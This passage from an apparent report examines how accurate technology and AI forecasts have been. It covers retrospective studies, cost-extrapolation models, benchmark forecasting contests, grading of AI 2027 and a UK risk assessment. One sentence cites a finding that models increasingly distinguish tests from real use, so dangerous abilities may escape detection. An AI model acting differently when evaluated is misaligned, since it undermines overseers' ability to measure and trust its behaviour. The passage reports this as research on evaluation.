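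Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill is only part of what makes an employee useful. Much of the knowledge a company relies on isn't written down, and someone has to be responsible for mistakes. They expect companies to give AI more freedom only gradually, as they see how it performs in real use. Others answer that a capable enough AI could learn on the job and do much of the work of reorganising the company itself, and that competitors would take customers from any company that waited.

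Evidence from the software company studied by He and colleagues partly supports each side. When human reviewers became the bottleneck, AI took over much of the reviewing within months, a kind of work electric motors could not do. But AI made little difference to older code, even though the company was unusually eager to use it. If that is typical, the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly new systems and companies replace old ones. This may take a few years in software and much longer in hospitals or power grids.

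Part of the dispute is about pace. Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in late 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a form of AGI much stronger than anything then available, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen.

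### Uses that nobody has listed

A specialised system's purpose limits the effects that a forecaster has to consider. A program that reads X-rays may miss a tumour or take some work away from a radiologist, but it won't write a fraudulent email. General-purpose models have no such limit. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) already gave the breadth of AI's applications, and how often they change, as a reason that AI is especially hard to forecast. It also suggested that single branches of AI could each become a general-purpose technology.

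Listing more uses of generative AI wouldn't make its effects predictable. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account implies that many uses of a general-purpose technology are inventions, made by people in industries that its developers know little about. Uses also combine abilities, and twenty abilities make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Nobody can tell beforehand which few combinations will matter.

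Access to AI also changes what people try to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adoption raised managers' output the most, by about 86%, and many of them had written little code before. Some programmers in METR's second trial said they chose different tasks when they had AI agents. A forecaster who listed everyone's tasks in 2024 and estimated how much faster AI would make each one would have missed both changes.

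Harmful uses are hard to list for the same reasons, and often depend on the same abilities as beneficial ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps a company repair them and a criminal exploit them. The net effect depends on who uses it first, which can't be determined by testing the model alone. Tests can also miss an ability that developers are looking for. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

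Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but if governments wait for firm evidence, people may already have been harmed. A regulator can approve an X-ray program for one use after that use has been tested, but much of the evidence about a general-purpose model's uses comes from people already using it.

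## How accurate short-term technology forecasts have been

Researchers have checked more than a thousand old technology forecasts, few of them related to AI. The largest effort began in 2011 at the Tauri Group, a US consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. Tauri did its first two studies for the Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the first study, which covered some 300 forecasts.

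Carie Mullins led the second study in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and found enough evidence of what had happened to settle 1,055. The forecasts were about technology itself. The 2012 report's definition, quoted in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), covers new technologies, improvements to existing ones and their spread to new uses, but not effects on jobs or prices.

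Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of forecasts, including the kind of technology, how mature it was and where the forecast was published. Only the forecasting method and the lead time had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts with short lead times were more accurate than those with long ones. In the larger study, forecasts that extended a numerical trend were also more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-term ones.

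Mullins's team defined "short term" as 1 to 5 years, "mid term" as 6 to 10 and "long term" as 11 to 25 in a lexicon they drew up for the 2012 study and later refined. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues, drawing on interviews at US government agencies, defined short-term forecasts as 0 to 5 years, medium-term as 5 to 20 and long-term as 20 to 30. A 15-year forecast is therefore long-term on the first scale and medium-term on the second, but the short-term ranges are nearly the same.

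New Space Economy's account ranks the three lead times by accuracy but gives no success rate for any of them, so short-term forecasts could have been right most of the time or only more often than the others. The team also tried to use the forecasts' recorded attributes to predict which ones would succeed, but failed, so much of what made a forecast accurate was either luck or something nobody had recorded.

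### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were more likely to have happened by the time the researchers checked, while forecasts made with quantitative methods came closer to the actual date. They concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

This is plausible, because an engineer may know that a design is sound and funded without knowing how long testing will take. The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and similarly found that the more accurate futurists had deep knowledge of their field. But the two kinds of forecaster also tend to answer different questions. Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that somebody already measures, such as processor speed, while people often ask experts about things that don't exist yet.

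A third study casts doubt on the experts' advantage, at least for long lead times. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts with lead times of ten years or more, on subjects from space technology to population. After outliers were removed, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) described events with a known date of occurrence, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends (67%). However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. The low percentage could just as easily be due to that group of experts, or to the adventurous questions RAND asked them, as to a weakness of experts in general.

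### What counts as a success

A forecast that names a year is almost never exactly right, so anyone who scores it has to decide how close is close enough. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. For a lead time of *t* years, the window of acceptable dates, counting the predicted year itself, is

$$w = 1 + 2 \times 0.3\,t \text{ years}$$

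A forecast made in 2010 that a product will go on sale in 2013 counts as correct if it misses by no more than 0.9 years either way, so the window is 2.8 years wide. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 can miss by six years, so any date from 1994 to 2006 counts, a window of 13 years.

Mullins also calculated how often a guess would succeed, assuming that the event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year period. The chance is 2.8/59, or 4.7%, for the 3-year forecast and 13/59, or 22%, for the 20-year one. Equal success rates at different lead times therefore don't mean equal skill. The 2018 results show how much this matters:

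| Lead time | Forecasts that succeeded | Success rate of a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 23% to 38% |

The forecasts Mullins studied had almost the same success rate at every lead time. But ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as a guess with the same window, while those for more than 20 years did about as well as a guess. Mullins concluded that no lead time was more accurate than another and that all of them beat guessing, but missed this difference by comparing every forecast with a single guessing rate of 21%. That rate is an average over lead times from 1 to 36 years, although the sample contained no forecasts under ten years. An average from 10 to 36 years would be about 25%.

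The rule makes the 2012 result more convincing. Mullins used statistical tests developed for the earlier studies, so those studies probably judged success in much the same way. If they did, short-term forecasts succeeded more often even though the event had to occur within a much narrower window.

However, this method favors vague forecasts. When a forecast gives a range of dates, Mullins uses that range as the window, and the lexicon turns "soon" into a range of one to five years. A forecast of "soon" therefore gets a window of five years, while "in three years" gets 2.8 years.

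### Do people overestimate the short run?

Amara's law is a popular saying that people overestimate how much a technology will change things in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. *The Perils of Prediction* attributes the saying to Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a US research group. The usual explanation is that a new technology attracts press coverage and creates expectations that it can't meet. After the excitement fades, people fail to notice how much the technology is becoming part of ordinary life.

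If the saying applies to dates, events forecast for the next few years should tend to happen late, and those forecast for the distant future should tend to happen early. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007), a review of five decades of US forecasts, also found errors in both directions. Systems for integrating whole factories fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while some other technologies did far better than predicted.

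This rules out a general bias towards optimism among events that did happen, but it doesn't rule out Amara's law. If every short-term forecast were too early and every long-term one too late, a sample with equal numbers of each would still look balanced, so a test of the law has to separate the errors by lead time.

Mullins's later study can test the long-run half of Amara's law, because all of its forecasts were long-term. If the law holds, events should have happened earlier than forecast. The median error was zero for scenarios, mathematical models and qualitative trends. The 19 realised expert forecasts do fit the law, since the events happened about six years earlier than predicted on average, but these forecasts are again mostly from the 1964 RAND study. Errors also did not shift earlier or later as the lead time grew from 10 to 36 years. These studies therefore give little support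 to the long-run half of Amara's law and do not test the short-run half.

Forecasts can be too optimistic overall even when their average error is zero, because the error can be calculated only for events that have happened. Suppose forecasters predict ten inventions for 2020. Three arrive in 2018, three in 2022, and four never arrive. The average error for the six that arrived is zero, but seven of the ten forecasts were too optimistic. In the 2018 study, only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had a date from which to calculate an error.

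Amara's law may also be about how important a technology will be rather than when it will arrive. A forecaster could have predicted the exact year electric motors would reach factories and still have badly overestimated their effect on productivity by 1900.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each on a five-point scale. On average, they judged about 45% of the list accurate. They gave some of the best ratings to widespread business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of the worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

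About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady improvements and falling prices that were already under way by 1967, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to follow. Cheaper equipment also let more people experiment with it, which helped the trend continue. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but found nothing in their data to explain why.

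Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied the record of long-range forecasts, considers a milder reading of that remark but thinks they expected about that share of the innovations to come true. He reasons that they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have given the main list higher ones. If they had given each of the 100 innovations a probability of 92%, and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

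Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book, including some on population and the economy, and counted 12 (38%) as successes. The two results are fairly close, even though Albright relied on a panel's impressions and Mullins on dates.

Other long-term forecasts have done better. In the 1990s, several authors described the military technology they expected by 2020, from unmanned vehicles to missiles. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) judged these forecasts quite accurate overall. In Mullins's sample, success rates for individual documents with at least 15 forecasts ranged from 7% for the first report of the UN's climate panel to 68% for a set of trend forecasts by NASA. This variation makes it hard to separate the effect of a method from that of the people who used it. For example, all of Mullins's qualitative trend forecasts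 came from one NASA report.

Economic forecasts did worst, succeeding 18% of the time compared with 37% for technology forecasts. The choice of methods doesn't seem to explain this. About 53% of the economic forecasts used scenarios, 37% used models and 10% used quantitative trends. If the forecasts using each method had matched that method's average success rate, about 35% of the economic forecasts would have succeeded. This is some evidence that economic outcomes are harder to forecast than technology, though few of these forecasts were about the economic effects of a particular technology.

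### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. The results disappointed him, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from them. Several of his objections apply to short-term forecasts too.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, experts predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Mullins nevertheless rejected only 8 of 769 forecasts as too vague to assess. Of the forecasts whose outcome the team could establish, 41% needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation, so a different team might have scored many of them differently.

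Converting every forecast into a date also exaggerates small errors when a quantity changes slowly. If a country's farmland grows by 0.2% a year, a forecast that is 3% too high will come true 15 years late. With growth of 3% a year, the same error makes it only one year late. The conversion works well for a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005, within the window of 8.4 years either way. The team had to decide how to treat RAND's prediction that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, because such a weapon, the bazooka, had existed since 1942.

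Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters rarely say how confident they are, so nobody can check their calibration. Even when forecasters did express different levels of confidence, Mullins's lexicon treats "likely", "probably" and "will" alike, as predictions that the event will happen, and excludes anything with a probability between 40% and 60%. Under this rule, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a 65% chance would be marked wrong about a third of the time.

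Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the forecasts were difficult. A forecaster could build an accurate record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a simple extrapolation, or with a poll of educated people taken when the forecasts were made, but such comparisons are seldom available. He doesn't find the guessing models in Fye and colleagues' and Mullins's studies convincing. Treating an event as equally likely in any of 59 years doesn't fit predictable developments, such as next year's computer chips being faster than this year's, which is nearly certain.

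Mullins's test against guessing is also flawed because a method passes unless there is strong evidence that it is worse than a guess. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guesses, but the sample was too small to prove them worse. Mullins therefore listed them among the methods that beat guessing, even though the results didn't show that they did.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed his studies of forecasting with a baseline. He asked experts about politics and economics rather than technology. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he knew how often a random answer would be right. The experts' accuracy was closer to chance on forecasts mostly three to five years ahead than on forecasts one or two years ahead, but the drop was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected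 from the usual descriptions of the result.

Selection affects all of these studies. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to cite its famous successes, while sceptics tend to cite its famous failures. Scoring every forecast in a document is much better, but researchers still have to leave out the ones they can't check. In 2018 Mullins established the outcome of 435 of 761 assessable forecasts, and 152 of the 435 (35%) succeeded. The success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20%, if all the others failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded. The sample also contained no forecasts that something would *not* happen, so a sceptic who correctly dismissed human hibernation in 1967 would have earned no credit.

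### Extrapolating the cost of a technology

Cost records avoid many of these problems. Prices require little interpretation, and a computer can use the same method to make a forecast from every past year, including the years that produce bad forecasts. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using historical data on 53 technologies.

Their model is a random walk with drift. The drift is the average percentage by which a technology gets cheaper each year. A random shock then makes the actual fall in any year larger or smaller than average. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *t* years ahead. If *σ* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

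$$E[\text{error}^2] = \sigma^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The *t* term comes from future shocks, one each year. Because the shocks are independent, their expected squared sizes add up. The *t*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift. Averaging *m* past changes gives an estimate with an expected squared error of *σ*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same error every year, so after *t* years the error is *t* times as large and its square is *t*² times as large.

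The table shows the typical error for an illustrative technology with yearly shocks of about 10%. A factor of 1.24 means the actual cost is typically about 24% above the forecast or a similar proportion below it.

| Lead time | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.12 | factor of 1.11 |
| 3 years | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 5 years | 1.37 | 1.28 |
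| 10 years | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 years | 2.72 | 1.88 |

More historical data barely improves a one-year forecast, because nearly all of the error comes from that year's random shock. It greatly improves a 20-year forecast, because a small error in the estimated trend grows over the years.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from many past dates, estimating the drift from only the few years before each date, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Errors grew with lead time roughly as the formula predicts but were somewhat larger, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to affect the next year as well. Once they allowed for this, errors from very different technologies and lead times followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a realistic range to a cost forecast, which Kahn and Wiener could not do.

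The same model shows how misleading the 30% rule can be. Suppose a technology gets 10% cheaper each year, with shocks of 10%, and a forecaster with 20 years of data predicts when its cost will reach some level. Dividing the typical error in cost by the yearly fall gives the approximate error in years:

$$\text{timing error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{t + \frac{t^2}{m}}$$

where *μ* is the yearly fall. For a date three years away, the typical error is 1.9 years, about twice the 0.9 years that the rule allows. For a date 20 years away, it is 6.3 years, only just above the allowance of six. The rule would record more successes for the 20-year forecast, although its error in years is more than three times as large.

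Farmer and Lafond's test has its own selection problem. A technology has a long price record only if companies keep making it, so the test mostly leaves out abandoned technologies. Its results are therefore better evidence of how fast a successful technology will get cheaper than of which technologies will succeed. The method also needs a price to start from, so in 1967 it could have helped Kahn and Wiener with their forecasts about computers but not with those about human hibernation, which had no price.

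## How accurate short-term forecasts about AI have been

Researchers measure benchmark scores again with each new model, which gives AI forecasters something like the price records that Farmer and Lafond used. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting the best score on each benchmark as of the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews the first two rounds.

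The forecasters made their largest error on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022. The best model reached 50.3%, about what they had predicted for 2025. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges they had considered 90% likely. Their errors on the other two benchmarks were smaller. They expected slightly too little progress in recognising actions in videos (73.0%, against 75.3%) and slightly too much in classifying images altered to fool the model (70.4%, against 66.6%).

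The MATH result also depended on a single day. Google published Minerva, the model that set the record, on 30 June 2022, just as the round closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

The average payout was about $20 a question, which may have discouraged effort. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026, and 50.3% was already near the 75th percentile of their forecast.

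Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second round, and both results fell comfortably within his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again far underestimated MMLU. Steinhardt had pointed out in advance that their median for MMLU, then 72.5%, was too low, because he calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The test had only two questions, and Steinhardt graded his own forecasts.

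### The tournament of 2022

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and shorter-term developments in technology. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had reached their resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened on four questions about AI.

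| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four results are closely related, so a forecaster who underestimated language models on one question would probably have done so on all four.

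Part of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about a recent result. Steinhardt found that in the tournament's first stage they gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. They later raised their forecasts. The experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva.

The superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, about 32 times the actual amount. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

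### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the following year, and 421 did. About half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their median forecasts on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
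|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. Some respondents had an advantage, however, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record to 24%. The median forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Many respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

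The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. The outcomes depended as much on OpenAI's decisions as on what its models could do.

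The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. About half of this error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based on an outdated figure for OpenAI. The true starting value was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as high. The rest came from underestimating growth, as respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold and it grew 4.8-fold. Multiplied together, the two errors explain why actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast.

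Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third out of the 421. She reports that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that she predicted revenue of $17 billion. She forecast $110 billion for December 2026. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the figure she gives for 2025.

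Her forecast of the task horizon looked too low within a few weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at 50% reliability would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's existing tasks could not measure a horizon that long, so if her first forecast proves wrong, it may be impossible to say by how much.

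A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute was even more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest task horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is one doubling about every seven months. Doubling every four months, as in most recent estimates, would bring it to about 6.4 hours. The forecast can't be checked until 31 December, but it implies that progress will slow to its older rate.

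### Scenarios covering several years

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It predicts, in story form, what would happen in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) assesses 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Five of the seven wrong predictions were about 2024, the furthest ahead of the three years.

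The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, mostly by intuition, then changed several scores after comments from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Clara Collier disagreed with the grader about one of the best-rated predictions, that nobody would train a substantially larger model in 2024. She told Kokotajlo in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), that some developers had. The prediction doesn't define "substantially larger", so both verdicts are defensible.

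Kokotajlo's best predictions were about how developers would use the technology. He wrote that by 2025 they would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, in organised groups that he called "bureaucracies". This is a fair description of reasoning models and agents. He told Collier he had been too optimistic about how fast companies would build chip factories. He also predicted that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate networks for different political groups. This didn't happen, although he thinks the effect of propaganda is still very uncertain.

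He denies that he generally overestimates how quickly AI spreads. In his story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. Bengio and colleagues' figure of at least 700 million weekly users is closer to his prediction than to this correction.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains enough numbers to measure its pace. If the scenario has something happening after six months and it actually takes nine, reality is moving at about 67% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall figure at about 65%, and in July 2026 the authors raised it to about 75%. They were grading themselves, and the result depends on some choices they made:

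- To reach 65%, they averaged the results within each subject, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the subjects. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 are about compute, where the scenario did well. This happens to match the later figure, but it comes from a different calculation.
- Progress in the task horizon was at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of their model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
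- They later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, which made the scenario look further ahead of reality on this measure.

The scenario was furthest off on software repairs. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged most of their descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and found that it led by two months at most.

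By the spring of 2026, however, AI agents had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected over the previous three to five months, according to their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A scenario can therefore predict progress that is too fast for one year and too slow for the next few months, so a single percentage describes it only up to the date of grading.

### A slowdown in 2025

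Some forecasters expected 2025 to be a year of slower progress. In *General intelligence*, Joseph Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, wrote that he expected "progress in training foundation models to slow down" because of scaling limits and the rising cost of running models. He hoped people would instead build new products, especially agents, on top of existing models. Gonzalez had a stake in that work as a co-founder of RunLLM, which builds technical support agents.

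Whether Gonzalez was right depends on what "training" covers. His forecast was probably right about pre-training. The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the AI Futures Project's best guess is that no company did a substantially larger training run in 2025 than GPT-4.5's, which was released that February. But training also includes reinforcement learning, which improved quickly, and the best scores on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rose sharply. Anyone who took his forecast to mean that AI would improve more slowly in 2025 would have been badly wrong.

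In Kokotajlo's story, enthusiasm for chatbots fades in 2024 and the number of users grows more slowly, because most people who want one already have one. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists this commercial slowdown among his worst predictions.

### Radiologists, driverless cars and agents

The best-known failed forecast about jobs came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals now use many programs that read scans, but they still employ radiologists, and American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He thought he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. His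 2016 statement combined a forecast about ability with advice about training, and the advice was wrong even if programs now match radiologists on some scans.

Forecasts about driverless cars also put their arrival too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides without a driver to the public in 2020. That was three years later than Brin predicted, and the service covered only part of Phoenix, Arizona, while he had described a technology for everyone. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, five years late, with far fewer than a million cars and an employee in each one to watch for problems.

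For 2025, many of the boldest forecasts were about agents doing office work. In January, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes this forecast almost impossible to refute, and agents did change the output of some software teams. In March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, judges this false in any sense that matters, because line counts are a poor measure of who did the work. An online commentator predicted that the agent Manus would be able to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, which did not happen.

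Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, one was right, one was partly right and ten were wrong. Nine of the ten overestimated AI. The tenth, which Taylor made in 2023, underestimated it by predicting that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so the collection can't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

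*AI 2027* was more cautious about agents than these forecasts, and more accurate. It predicted that personal assistants able to order a meal or edit a spreadsheet would struggle to become widely used in 2025, and that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. It expected programmers and researchers to find agents useful sooner. Its authors judge this broadly correct and cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025.

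### The UK government's assessment, claim by claim

In October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published a forecast titled *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The forecast is unusually easy to check in one respect, because it includes a scale that converts words into probabilities. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%.

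The deadline is less clear. The assessment mostly says "to 2025" or "by 2025", which could mean the start or the end of the year, but it once refers to the next 18 months, which would end in April 2025. The table uses the end of 2025, which is the strictest test of a forecast that something won't happen.

| Claim | Stated probability | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development will slow | 25–35% | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before | Did not happen |
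| Developers will release larger and better language models | 95–100% | OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025 | Happened |
| Open models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | In late 2025 the best open models were four to eight months behind | Did not happen |
| Generative AI will fully automate hacking | 25–35% | In 2025, models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks | Did not happen |
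| The race to build the best models will intensify | 95–100% | The leading company's advantage was at most two months at the end of 2025 | Probably happened, but the claim gives no measure |
| AI will let less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were beyond them | 95–100% | People without scientific training wrote better laboratory instructions with AI | Partly supported |
| Criminals will adopt AI as fast as the general public | 80–90% | No reliable count of criminals who use AI | Not gradable |
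| Criminals' use of AI will make scams, ransomware, abuse images and other crimes more frequent and more sophisticated | 80–90% | Abuse images increased; other crimes have many causes | Right on one crime, otherwise not gradable |
| The need for physical supplies will still hinder sophisticated terrorist attacks | 95–100% | Almost any difficulty in getting materials would count | Too vague |
| AI will speed up fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology | 40–50% | No stated amount or measure | Too vague |
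| Threats that nobody anticipated will emerge | 95–100% | Almost any new incident would count | Too vague |

The claim about hacking came closest to being wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found that in early 2024 leading models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete some expert-level tasks, which usually need more than ten years of experience. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, while people made a few important decisions. The claim was right because of the word "fully". Anthropic's report would have been good evidence against a claim that AI was unlikely to do most of the work in a hacking campaign.

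The claim about open models was right, although the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made a stronger forecast, that open models would fade, which proved wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one person's grading of the essay's main predictions, lists this forecast as the clearest miss.

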